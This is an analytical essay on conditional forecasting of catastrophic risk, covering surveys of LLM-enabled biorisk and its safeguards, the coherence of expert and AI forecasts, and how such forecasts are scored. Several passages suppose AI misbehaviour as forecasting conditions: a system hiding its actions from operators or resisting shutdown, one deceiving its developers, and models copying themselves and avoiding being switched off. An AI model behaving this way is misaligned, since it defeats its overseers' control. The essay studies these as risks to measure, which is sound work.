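The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a much larger survey, published in July 2025. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any assumptions and then under thirteen scenarios about what large language models could do.

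The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Estimates rose by similar amounts for some other AI capabilities, and generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two measures in place. One would require leading models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety restrictions. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

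| Median expert's risk of an epidemic in 2028 | Safeguards not assumed | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | missing |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 0.4% |

The 1.5% estimate does not belong in this table because the comparison for the influenza scenario starts from 1.25%. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives 1.5% for several capabilities and then says that safeguards lowered the experts' estimate back to 0.4%, so a reader could easily take the two figures as a before and after. Starting from 1.25%, safeguards cut the estimated risk by 68%, rather than the 73% that results from starting at 1.5%.

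The missing number is the risk with safeguards but without the capability. If we call it x, the additive interaction term is

0.4 − 1.25 − x + 0.3 = −0.55 − x percentage points

Since x can't be less than zero, the term is negative whatever the experts would have answered. If the safeguards were useless without the capability, x would be 0.3% and the term would be −0.85. The term is negative because safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk if AI has spread the skill widely, but can remove at most 0.3 points if it hasn't, since the total risk is then only 0.3%.

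The ratio that measures the multiplicative interaction could be above or below 1. It is 1 if x is about 0.1%, which would mean that safeguards cut the risk by roughly two thirds in both worlds. Screening DNA orders might achieve something like that, since it would also obstruct attackers who never use AI, whereas protecting language models against jailbreaks would do little to stop them. A government deciding when to introduce screening would want to know x, because screening would already be worth a good deal if x were 0.1% but would be worth having only as insurance against the capability if x were 0.3%.

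These calculations treat the medians as if one expert had given them all, though possibly no one in the survey did. The 0.3% is also not exactly the risk with neither the capability nor the safeguards, because experts giving a baseline would have allowed for some chance of both. The interaction's exact size may therefore be off, but it should still be negative on the additive scale, because the gap between 1.25% and 0.4% is much larger than the baseline.

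*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* leaves a different pair of cells empty. It models attacks by lone terrorists and supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. The yearly risk of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. These estimates cover the cases where AI provides neither ability and both, but not those where it helps only with synthesis or only with planning. A positive additive interaction is likely because a terrorist needs both a pathogen and a plan, but confirming it would require the two missing estimates.

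The author converts the increase to 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most of the expected harm probably comes from outbreaks that kill far more than the 100,000 people specified in the institute's survey.

### When the condition came true early

Most of the institute's respondents expected no AI system to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

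An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% given the test result cannot consistently think the result more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the result is in, the expert's estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, provided the expert meant the conditional forecast and has learned nothing else important.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey the institute ran after August 2025 of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, well below 1.5%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were different, so the results don't show that anyone changed their forecast. But a model passing the test seems to have alarmed people less than the prospect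 of it had. Perhaps the earlier experts assumed that a model able to beat virologists on a written test would also make beginners competent in a laboratory.

A randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site gave some reason to separate the two. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to language models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. The trial used models available in the summer of 2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect from newer ones.

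After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply:

| Novices who complete the core tasks in the repeat trial | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
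| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with language models, 5% with the internet only | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each additional percentage point of success therefore adds a little over 0.02 points to the risk. The 1.3% is close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza. The tasks are not identical, but most forecasters thought that success at one would be closely correlated with success at the other. The similarity between the two panels' answers is mildly reassuring. Forecasters expected 7% of the novices with language models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they did not think these worlds were near.

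These questions vary only what AI can do. If the same people also answered them assuming that DNA sellers must screen every order, the answer for the 5% row would come close to filling the empty cell in the 2025 survey.

### Conditional questions on platforms and dashboards

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put four conditional pairs on Metaculus. These improve on their own survey by asking directly for the risk of extinction if the indicator event does not happen, so readers can calculate the risk ratio without first having to derive that probability. But none of the four pairs concerns a war between great powers.

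Commercial markets have been slow to try conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, this is partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. AI forecasters have neither problem, and some companies that build them already offer conditional forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of risk forecasts made by a group of AI models. Every week, the models search the web and estimate the probabilities of AI-related catastrophes, biological catastrophes and cyberattacks, with a short explanation. They also estimate how these risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

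Those conditional answers could show how much of the dependence between two catastrophes comes from AI progress as a common cause. As an invented example, suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a biological catastrophe and an AI takeover each have a 2% probability under fast progress and a 1% probability under slow progress. If nothing else connects them, the two are only 11% more likely to coincide than if they were independent, even though fast progress doubles each risk. Any greater dependence would need another explanation, such as an AI system using a pathogen.

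These models' forecasts call for particular caution. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them, apparently because they did not fully understand the condition. The models have since improved, but experts who spoke to the blog still considered them worse at conditional forecasts than the best superforecasters.

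### A pair of questions about war and misalignment

None of these surveys asked how likely the deployment of a misaligned AI system would be if great powers went to war. Unconditional forecasts can only set limits on conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. Someone who accepts that figure and gives war a 20% chance over the same period could consistently put the risk of such a catastrophe given war anywhere from zero to 10%.

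A usable pair needs a war that anyone can recognise and a misaligned AI deployment that someone can eventually verify.

- There is a war if, between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2032, the regular armed forces of at least two of the United States, China and Russia fight one another and at least 1,000 of their military personnel die in the fighting within twelve months. Fighting through proxies and cyberattacks do not count.
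- There is a misaligned deployment if, between 1 January 2033 and 31 December 2037, an AI system in operational use causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage within a year, by doing something that nobody in charge of it intended or authorised. The system must also have concealed its actions from its operators or resisted their attempts to stop it.
- A panel of AI researchers and accident investigators decides the second question by majority vote at the end of 2042, on the basis of any credible public evidence, including documents that governments have released since.

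Forecasters would estimate the probability of the war, then the probability of a misaligned deployment if the war happens and if it doesn't. To measure the interaction, they would also need to answer the four questions about catastrophe.

Several of these criteria adapt questions by McCaslin and colleagues. The threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion comes from their question about AI accidents, and the requirement that nobody intended the harm comes from their question about a million deaths. Their question about power-seeking systems would be a poor outcome to use here because it resolves as "yes" only if developers try to disable the system. Commanders who are losing a war might keep a dangerous system running, so the war could lower the forecast even though the danger had increased.

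Armies at war will use many autonomous weapons, and some will kill the wrong people because they misread an image or lose a signal. Without the requirement of concealment or resistance, a faulty drone could count as a misaligned system, and war would raise the probability almost by definition.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Governments hide military accidents, especially in wartime, so a forecaster may think war makes misalignment more likely but proof of it less likely. Giving the panel until 2042 helps somewhat. Researchers could also ask forecasters what share of such incidents they expect to become public in each case, then adjust for the difference.

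The two periods do not overlap, which keeps the events in the right order but leaves out anything that goes wrong before 2033, when governments at war may be in the greatest hurry. Because AI progress could affect the likelihood of both events, the researcher should ask for both probabilities twice, once supposing fast progress up to the end of 2027 and once supposing slow progress.

The researcher should also ask separately about a war in which someone uses nuclear weapons. A long conventional war could push armies to deploy AI systems they barely understand, but a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and chip factories those systems depend on, making a misaligned deployment in the 2030s less likely. If forecasters averaged over both kinds of war, they might answer that war makes no difference, even though they believed each kind would change the risk a great deal.

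## Are the answers coherent, and does correcting them help?

A person's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. People who give conditional forecasts often break these rules at first, and correcting their answers tends to make the forecasts more accurate. But some of the best-known contradictions in AI risk forecasts appear only when we compare different people's answers or combine their medians, and may not mean that any forecaster made a mistake.

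### The rules in numbers

The first forecaster in the running example gives war a probability of 20%, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5.1% given war and 2.06% overall. War and catastrophe together then have a probability of 20% × 5.1%, or 1.02%. The overall risk can't be lower than that, because it includes all the futures with both. It would be highest if catastrophe also struck in every future without a war, which would add 80%. For any event c, therefore,

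P(U|c)P(c) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(U|c)P(c) + 1 − P(c)

The limits here are 1.02% and 81.02%, so the forecaster's 2.06% is acceptable, but 0.5% would not be.

If the forecaster also gives the risk without a war, the law of total probability fixes the overall risk exactly:

P(U) = P(U|c)P(c) + P(U|not c)P(not c)

In the example, 0.2 × 5.1% + 0.8 × 1.3% = 2.06%. The overall risk is a weighted average of the two conditional risks, so it must lie between them. Someone who answers 5% given war, 2% given no war and 1% overall has made a mistake, however likely they think war is.

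The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of the less likely one, and can't be lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 100%. If war has a probability of 20% and misaligned deployment 14%, the probability of both can be anything from zero to 14%. For likely events, the lower limit rises above zero, so events at 80% and 70% must have at least a 50% chance of both happening. But most dangers in AI risk surveys are unlikely, so these limits rule out only gross errors about dependence.

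### Contradictions in the conditional trees survey

The main survey by McCaslin and colleagues tested only the lower limit on P(U). Respondents whose answers broke this limit received one request per question to revise them, and the researchers later contacted anyone whose answers still conflicted. They write that forecasters often struggled at first, giving answers which implied that extinction and the indicator event together were more likely than extinction.

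Leaving out the upper limit probably did little harm. A superforecaster who puts extinction at 0.25% can exceed the limit only by giving the indicator event a probability above 99.75%. A very worried expert could exceed it more easily, for example by putting extinction at 50%, the event at 60% and extinction given the event at 10%. The last two answers limit the overall risk to at most 46%.

A bigger worry is how people fix their answers. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 0.1%, an event at 5%, and extinction given the event at 4%. The probability that both happen is then 0.2%, twice the stated total for extinction. The forecaster could lower the 4% to 2%, lower the 5% to 2.5%, or raise the total to 0.2%. Any of these changes removes the contradiction, but also implies zero risk of extinction without the event, which the forecaster almost certainly doesn't believe.

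These minimal corrections would also give the question an informativeness score between 38% and 47% of the maximum value of information, while the highest average score among the superforecasters was 6.34%. Correcting a mistaken answer as little as possible could therefore make an ordinary question look like an excellent warning sign. A better prompt would show respondents the risk their answers imply if the event does not happen, and ask whether they believe it.

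### The conjunction fallacy among professional forecasters

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

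The second group should have given the lower number, since relations could break down for many other reasons. Instead, their estimates had a geometric mean of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone. A question about American oil consumption produced a smaller difference. Participants gave a 30% drop a probability of 0.22%, but gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%.

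No one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The added event seems to have supplied a reason for the outcome. People who read only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of an invasion, or of how quickly one could lead to a break.

"War and misaligned deployment" has the same structure, because war is a reason to deploy a system in a hurry. A survey that asked one group about the combination and another about misaligned deployment alone might get a higher probability for the combination. The inflated joint probability would also exaggerate the interaction's contribution to total risk, which is the additive interaction term multiplied by the joint probability. Respondents who fill in every combination at once, with a total of 100%, can't rate the combination as more likely than misaligned deployment alone. They can still overestimate the danger in whichever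 combination is easiest to picture.

### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each saw one of three wordings of the question, chosen at random.

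| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. As in Istanbul, though, nobody saw both questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, based on the published standard deviations. The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances, although those groups had only about 150 people each. Naming the mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit did move the answers in the right direction.

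Respondents also divided 100% among several kinds of long-run effect on humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, an average of 9.0%. This is another mismatch, since that average is lower than the average for any of the three extinction questions, even though each participant also received one of those.

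The question format may have caused the gap, since people who have to spread 100% over several outcomes may leave less for the worst one than people who are asked only about that one. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that the survey's answers would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. Some may, but this is a less likely cause because it would take a lot of them to produce a gap this large. The gap also appears only in the averages. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%, the same as for two of the three extinction questions.

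Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs. They don't know which difference mattered. Even within the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

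Members of the public can be far more sensitive to how a question is asked. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so they may be less easily swayed.

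The latest wave, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general wording, and a mean of 18.2% for all three wordings together. These figures don't show whether respondents still give a higher probability for loss of control than for AI advances in general, because the combined mean doesn't separate the other two wordings. In 2023, those two averaged 16.9%, close to the general wording's 16.2%, although they differed from each other by 5 points. The median for the general wording doubled between the two waves, from 5% to 10%, but in 2023 mentioning loss of control alone made the same difference. The gap between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations has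 shrunk but is still 56 years (2042 and 2098).

These effects are large enough to matter when measuring interactions. Changing the named cause moved the AI researchers' average by 3 percentage points, and the interaction term in the running example is 4. If four separate groups each judged one combination of war and misalignment, and one description was more vivid than the others, the wording alone could produce an interaction. Using the same description of the catastrophe throughout, and asking the same people about all four combinations, would remove much of this danger.

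### Why medians don't multiply

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each judged assuming the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to review his argument. Carlsmith (2023) gives their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

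| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan strategically become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
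| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's own answers multiply to the total he stated, but the superforecasters' answers multiply to only a fifth of their stated total. Their first five answers imply a 0.5% probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity. A single person who gave those answers could not coherently put the overall risk at 1%, because the catastrophe in question requires that disempowerment.

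However, no single person gave these numbers. The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made final updates in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts. The 1% therefore seems to be the median of the overall estimates, which need not equal the product of the medians for each premise. Three coherent forecasters and two premises are enough to create a larger gap:

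| | Premise 1 | Premise 2, given premise 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Median | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Multiplying the median probabilities of the two premises gives 0.1%, a tenth of the median probability that both are true. Forecasters A and B each think a different premise is fairly likely, so the medians leave out both high answers. If the three forecasters had ranked in the same order on both premises, the product of the medians would have matched the median probability that both are true.

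Multiplying the forecasters' arithmetic mean answers gives the same figure as averaging their individual products only if high answers to one premise don't tend to go with high answers to another. If they do, multiplying the means gives too low a figure. Geometric means multiply correctly if every forecaster answers every question, is coherent and never answers zero.

The superforecasters may also have been incoherent as individuals. Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people don't fully imagine that all the earlier premises are true, or avoid extreme probabilities, so the product comes out too low. Good Judgment's survey asked whether multiplying gave people a different answer from the one they would have given directly. But a higher direct answer isn't necessarily better, because the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story seem too likely.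 To find out how much of the fivefold gap comes from individual errors, we would have to multiply each person's six answers and compare the product with that person's overall estimate.

The individual answers also need checking. In the public spreadsheet, Carlsmith replaced several of one forecaster's 0.01% entries because the written review better supported "less than .5%" or no answer. Using 0.01% instead of 0.5% at one step would make the product of that forecaster's probabilities fifty times smaller.

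The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. If one person gave both answers, they would imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. This is compatible with the superforecasters' overall 1% for Carlsmith's argument, because that figure covers only catastrophes by 2070.

### Why the tournament's risks don't add up

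The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1% from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 0.05% from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. These add up to about 8%, but the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%.

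The separate risks add up to less than the total, and overlap between them can't explain this difference. If an AI system used an engineered pathogen, the disaster might count under both headings, which would make the separate risks add up to more than the total. Some forecasters may have been thinking of causes not on the list. But medians don't have to add up, even if the list is complete and every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people give AI 5%, 1% and 1%, and nuclear weapons 1%, 5% and 1%, and all think the two never coincide. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%, but the median total is 6%.

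One person's answers can reveal how much they think two risks overlap. If someone puts catastrophes involving AI at 3%, those involving engineered pathogens at 2% and those involving either at 4%, their answers imply a 1% chance of a catastrophe involving both. A question about "either" may be easier to answer than one about "both", because it doesn't invite people to make up a story connecting the two.

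The tournament's conditional forecasts raise a similar problem. In one set of answers, the superforecasters' median risk of extinction from AI was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI exists by 2070. A person who gave both answers could put the probability of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, well below the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave. If the 1% was really 0.55% rounded up, the limit would be 41%, which is consistent with their 40%.

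### Finding the nearest coherent answers

When a person's answers conflict, a computer can replace them with the closest coherent set. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to misaligned deployment but 20% to war and misaligned deployment both happening. If we measure closeness by the sum of the squared changes, the corrected answers are both 15%.

The new answers are certain to have a better total Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table shows the sum of the scores for both questions.

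| What happens | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned deployment | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Misaligned deployment without war | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Misaligned deployment and war | 1.450 | 1.445 |

The coherent answers form a convex region whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent set of answers to the nearest point in that region brings it closer to every corner, and so to whichever outcome occurs. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, prove a similar result for a broad class of scoring rules.

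The guarantee applies only to the total. If no misaligned system is deployed, the correction makes that forecast worse by raising it from 10% to 15%. A researcher who cares more about that question than the other might be better off with the original answer. The guarantee is also weak where it matters most, since an improvement from 0.050 to 0.045 doesn't bring the forecast much closer to the truth.

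With conditional probabilities, the coherent sets of answers no longer form a convex region, because the rules multiply these probabilities by other answers. A program can avoid this by first converting P(U|c) into P(U and c). In the earlier example, where a forecaster put extinction at 0.1% but implied 0.2% for extinction and the event together, the program would set both to 0.15%. This again leaves no extinction risk in futures without the event, so the nearest coherent answers can describe a belief that nobody would hold.

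*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to groups. Its method finds one coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to everyone's answers, even if each person answered only some of the questions. This could be useful for studying interactions, because a survey of ten conditions has far too many combinations for one respondent to assess. But where few people have answered, the result depends heavily on the method.

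### Giving coherent people more weight

Contradictions may also help identify which forecasters have thought carefully or know the subject. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues tested this idea on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to more credible respondents, with coherence as one measure of credibility, made the combined forecasts more accurate.

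Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people extra questions related to the one of interest, corrected each person's answers to make them coherent, and then gave more weight to people whose answers needed less correction. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, they report improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that the average error in intelligence analysts' probabilities fell by 61% after they made each analyst's answers coherent and combined them across analysts. Some of that gain comes from combining the answers, which usually reduces error even without correction.

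These are good reasons to include a few redundant questions in a survey, but the gains may not carry over to AI catastrophes. The researchers could check the answers in these studies, and a person who contradicts themselves about an election may know little about politics. Forecasters who disagree about AI extinction often know each other's arguments well. A sceptic at 0.25% and a worried expert at 17% can both be perfectly coherent, and weighting by coherence would then treat them equally. If the worried expert made an arithmetic mistake on one question, the group's estimate of extinction risk could fall sharply.

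Prompting people to fix their answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did, also removes the evidence needed for this kind of weighting. Researchers can keep both the corrected answers and that evidence by saving the first answers before they ask for revisions. They could then test whether the people who needed the most prompting made worse forecasts on the questions that resolve by 2030.

### Consistency checks for language models

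Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can check their coherence far more thoroughly than a person's. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically generates related questions, asks a model to answer them and tests the answers against rules like the ones above, including the law of total probability.

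Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it, which puts different kinds of contradiction on one scale. Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance to misaligned deployment and a 20% chance to "war and misaligned deployment". A trader could buy a bet that pays a dollar if the first happens for 10 cents, and sell a bet that pays a dollar if the second happens for 20 cents. The trader would keep the 10-cent difference whatever happened, and would make another dollar if a misaligned deployment happened without a war.

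They found that the more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. This is encouraging for questions about 2100, where consistency can be checked without waiting for the outcome. Checking consistency also avoids a problem with testing models on past events, whose outcomes may have leaked into the models' training data or search results. But the relationship comes from ordinary forecasting questions, and a model could be good at those without understanding rare disasters.

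The checks also depend on putting each question to the model separately, because a model that is given all the questions together can calculate the last answer from the others. A model could also give consistent answers by repeating a popular estimate of AI risk that appeared many times in its training data, even if the estimate was poor.

### What coherence leaves open

The numbers in the running example are coherent even though they are all invented. Forecasters' answers can be just as coherent and still all be wrong.

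Coherence checks are especially weak for interaction terms. A forecaster can give any four probabilities for catastrophe under the four combinations of war and misalignment without being incoherent. Checking them is possible only if the survey also asks for the overall risk and the probability of each combination, and even then an inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Suppose the first forecaster had stated an overall risk of 1.7% instead of the 2.06% that the other answers imply. Any of the following changes would make the answers coherent.

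| Change | Additive interaction term |
|---|---|
| Raise the overall risk from 1.7% to 2.06% | +4.0 points |
| Lower the risk with neither condition from 1% to 0.5% | +3.5 points |
| Lower all four risks by 17% | +3.3 points |
| Lower the risk with both conditions from 10% to 4% | −2.0 points |

A program that kept the probabilities of the combinations fixed and changed the other five answers as little as possible would give +3.9 points. It would raise the overall risk to 1.93% and lower the risk with neither condition to 0.83%. It would barely change the 10% risk with both conditions, because that combination has a probability of only 6% and changing its risk does little to resolve the conflict. But the forecaster may well have been least sure of the 10%, since it describes the strangest of the four worlds. The researcher should therefore show the forecaster the conflict and ask which answer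 to change before letting a program decide.

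## Can conditional forecasts be checked against events?

Researchers can only partly check conditional forecasts against events, because they can score a forecast only if its condition comes true. They also can't reward forecasters for correctly predicting human extinction, since no one would be alive to collect. Less directly, researchers can ask forecasters again once a warning sign has appeared, give them similar questions that resolve quickly, or score how well they predict another panel's estimates.

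### Scoring and annulment

If a question's condition doesn't occur, forecasting platforms annul the question and don't score the answers. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) for three of the first forecaster's answers in the running example.

| What happens | War (20%) | Misaligned deployment given war (30%) | Misaligned deployment given no war (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and misaligned deployment | 0.64 | 0.49 | annulled |
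| War only | 0.64 | 0.09 | annulled |
| Misaligned deployment only | 0.04 | annulled | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.04 | annulled | 0.01 |

No row has a score in both of the last two columns. The forecaster believes misaligned deployment is three times as likely with a war as without one, but events will test only one of those two probabilities. They will test one in four of the answers about the risk of catastrophe under each combination of war and misalignment, and one in sixteen of the answers about combinations in the conditional trees survey.

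As in combinatorial markets, annulment also affects how much effort forecasters make. Suppose a week of research would show a forecaster that the right forecast given war is 60%, not 30%. If war occurs, the correction improves the expected Brier score by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09. But the probability of war is only 20%, so the expected improvement before anyone knows whether war will occur is 0.018. For a correction of the same size to the peacetime forecast, it would be 0.072. Forecasters who want a good score therefore have an incentive to study the likely conditions and guess at the unlikely ones, which often matter most to people studying catastrophes.

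A sponsor could compensate by paying more when an unlikely condition comes true, for example five times as much for a war with a 20% probability and a hundred times as much for one with a 1% probability. The average reward would then be the same for every condition, but forecasters would have a 99% chance of earning nothing for the less likely war, and some won't work hard for such a small chance of payment. Someone other than the forecaster would also have to set the probability of each condition.

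Extinction questions also make it hard to reward accuracy. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says the organizers of the institute's 2022 tournament set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. He says it is very hard to get people to care about winning $10 on questions about 2100. Even a large prize wouldn't work for extinction, since a sponsor could pay it only if humanity survived. The most profitable answer would be 0%, whatever the forecaster believed. In the main conditional trees survey, McCaslin and colleagues paid respondents a fixed sum for completing the questions, with no bonus for accuracy.

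Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters in that study gave this outcome an average probability of 99.75% and the concerned experts 83.2%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues for conditional forecasts where markets can't converge on good answers, such as on very long-run questions. The answers to these questions are also the hardest to check.

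### Asking again once the answer is known

McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again after the 2030 questions resolve. If an indicator event has happened, the researchers can compare each person's new estimate of extinction risk with the conditional estimate they gave in 2023.

A forecaster's earlier P(U|c) needn't match their estimate after c happens, even if they reasoned perfectly. P(U|c) should equal the average of their later estimates over all the ways c could come true, weighted by probability. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 2% if an AI system is caught deceiving its developers. They may think there is a two-thirds chance that the incident would be minor, in which case their estimate would be 0.5%, and a one-third chance that it would be serious, in which case it would be 5%. If a minor incident happens and they move to 0.5%, they have updated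 as they expected to, but a researcher who saw only the 2% and the 0.5% would count this as a failure.

Forecasters may also change their estimates for reasons unrelated to the event being tested, which makes their predictions harder to check. In early 2024, the researchers questioned seven of the superforecasters again for the survey of sixteen combinations. Two of them had already raised their overall estimates of extinction about fourfold, well before the 2030 deadline. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the combinations. On average, the superforecasters had expected a deceptive AI incident to raise their estimates by a factor of 3.2. If one had happened that winter, these two increases would have seemed to confirm the prediction, even if the incident hadn't caused them.

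Comparing forecasters with each other would be more convincing, because they all see roughly the same news. One superforecaster predicted a hundredfold rise in the risk of extinction if administrative disempowerment happened, while the other seven predicted no change on average. If it happens and only the first becomes much more worried, general news about AI would be a poor explanation. Still, the test would depend on one person, who thought disempowerment very unlikely.

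If the indicator event doesn't happen, there is usually less to measure. In the institute's earlier debate project, for example, participants considered whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave this a probability of about 1% and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, a change too small for a survey to detect.

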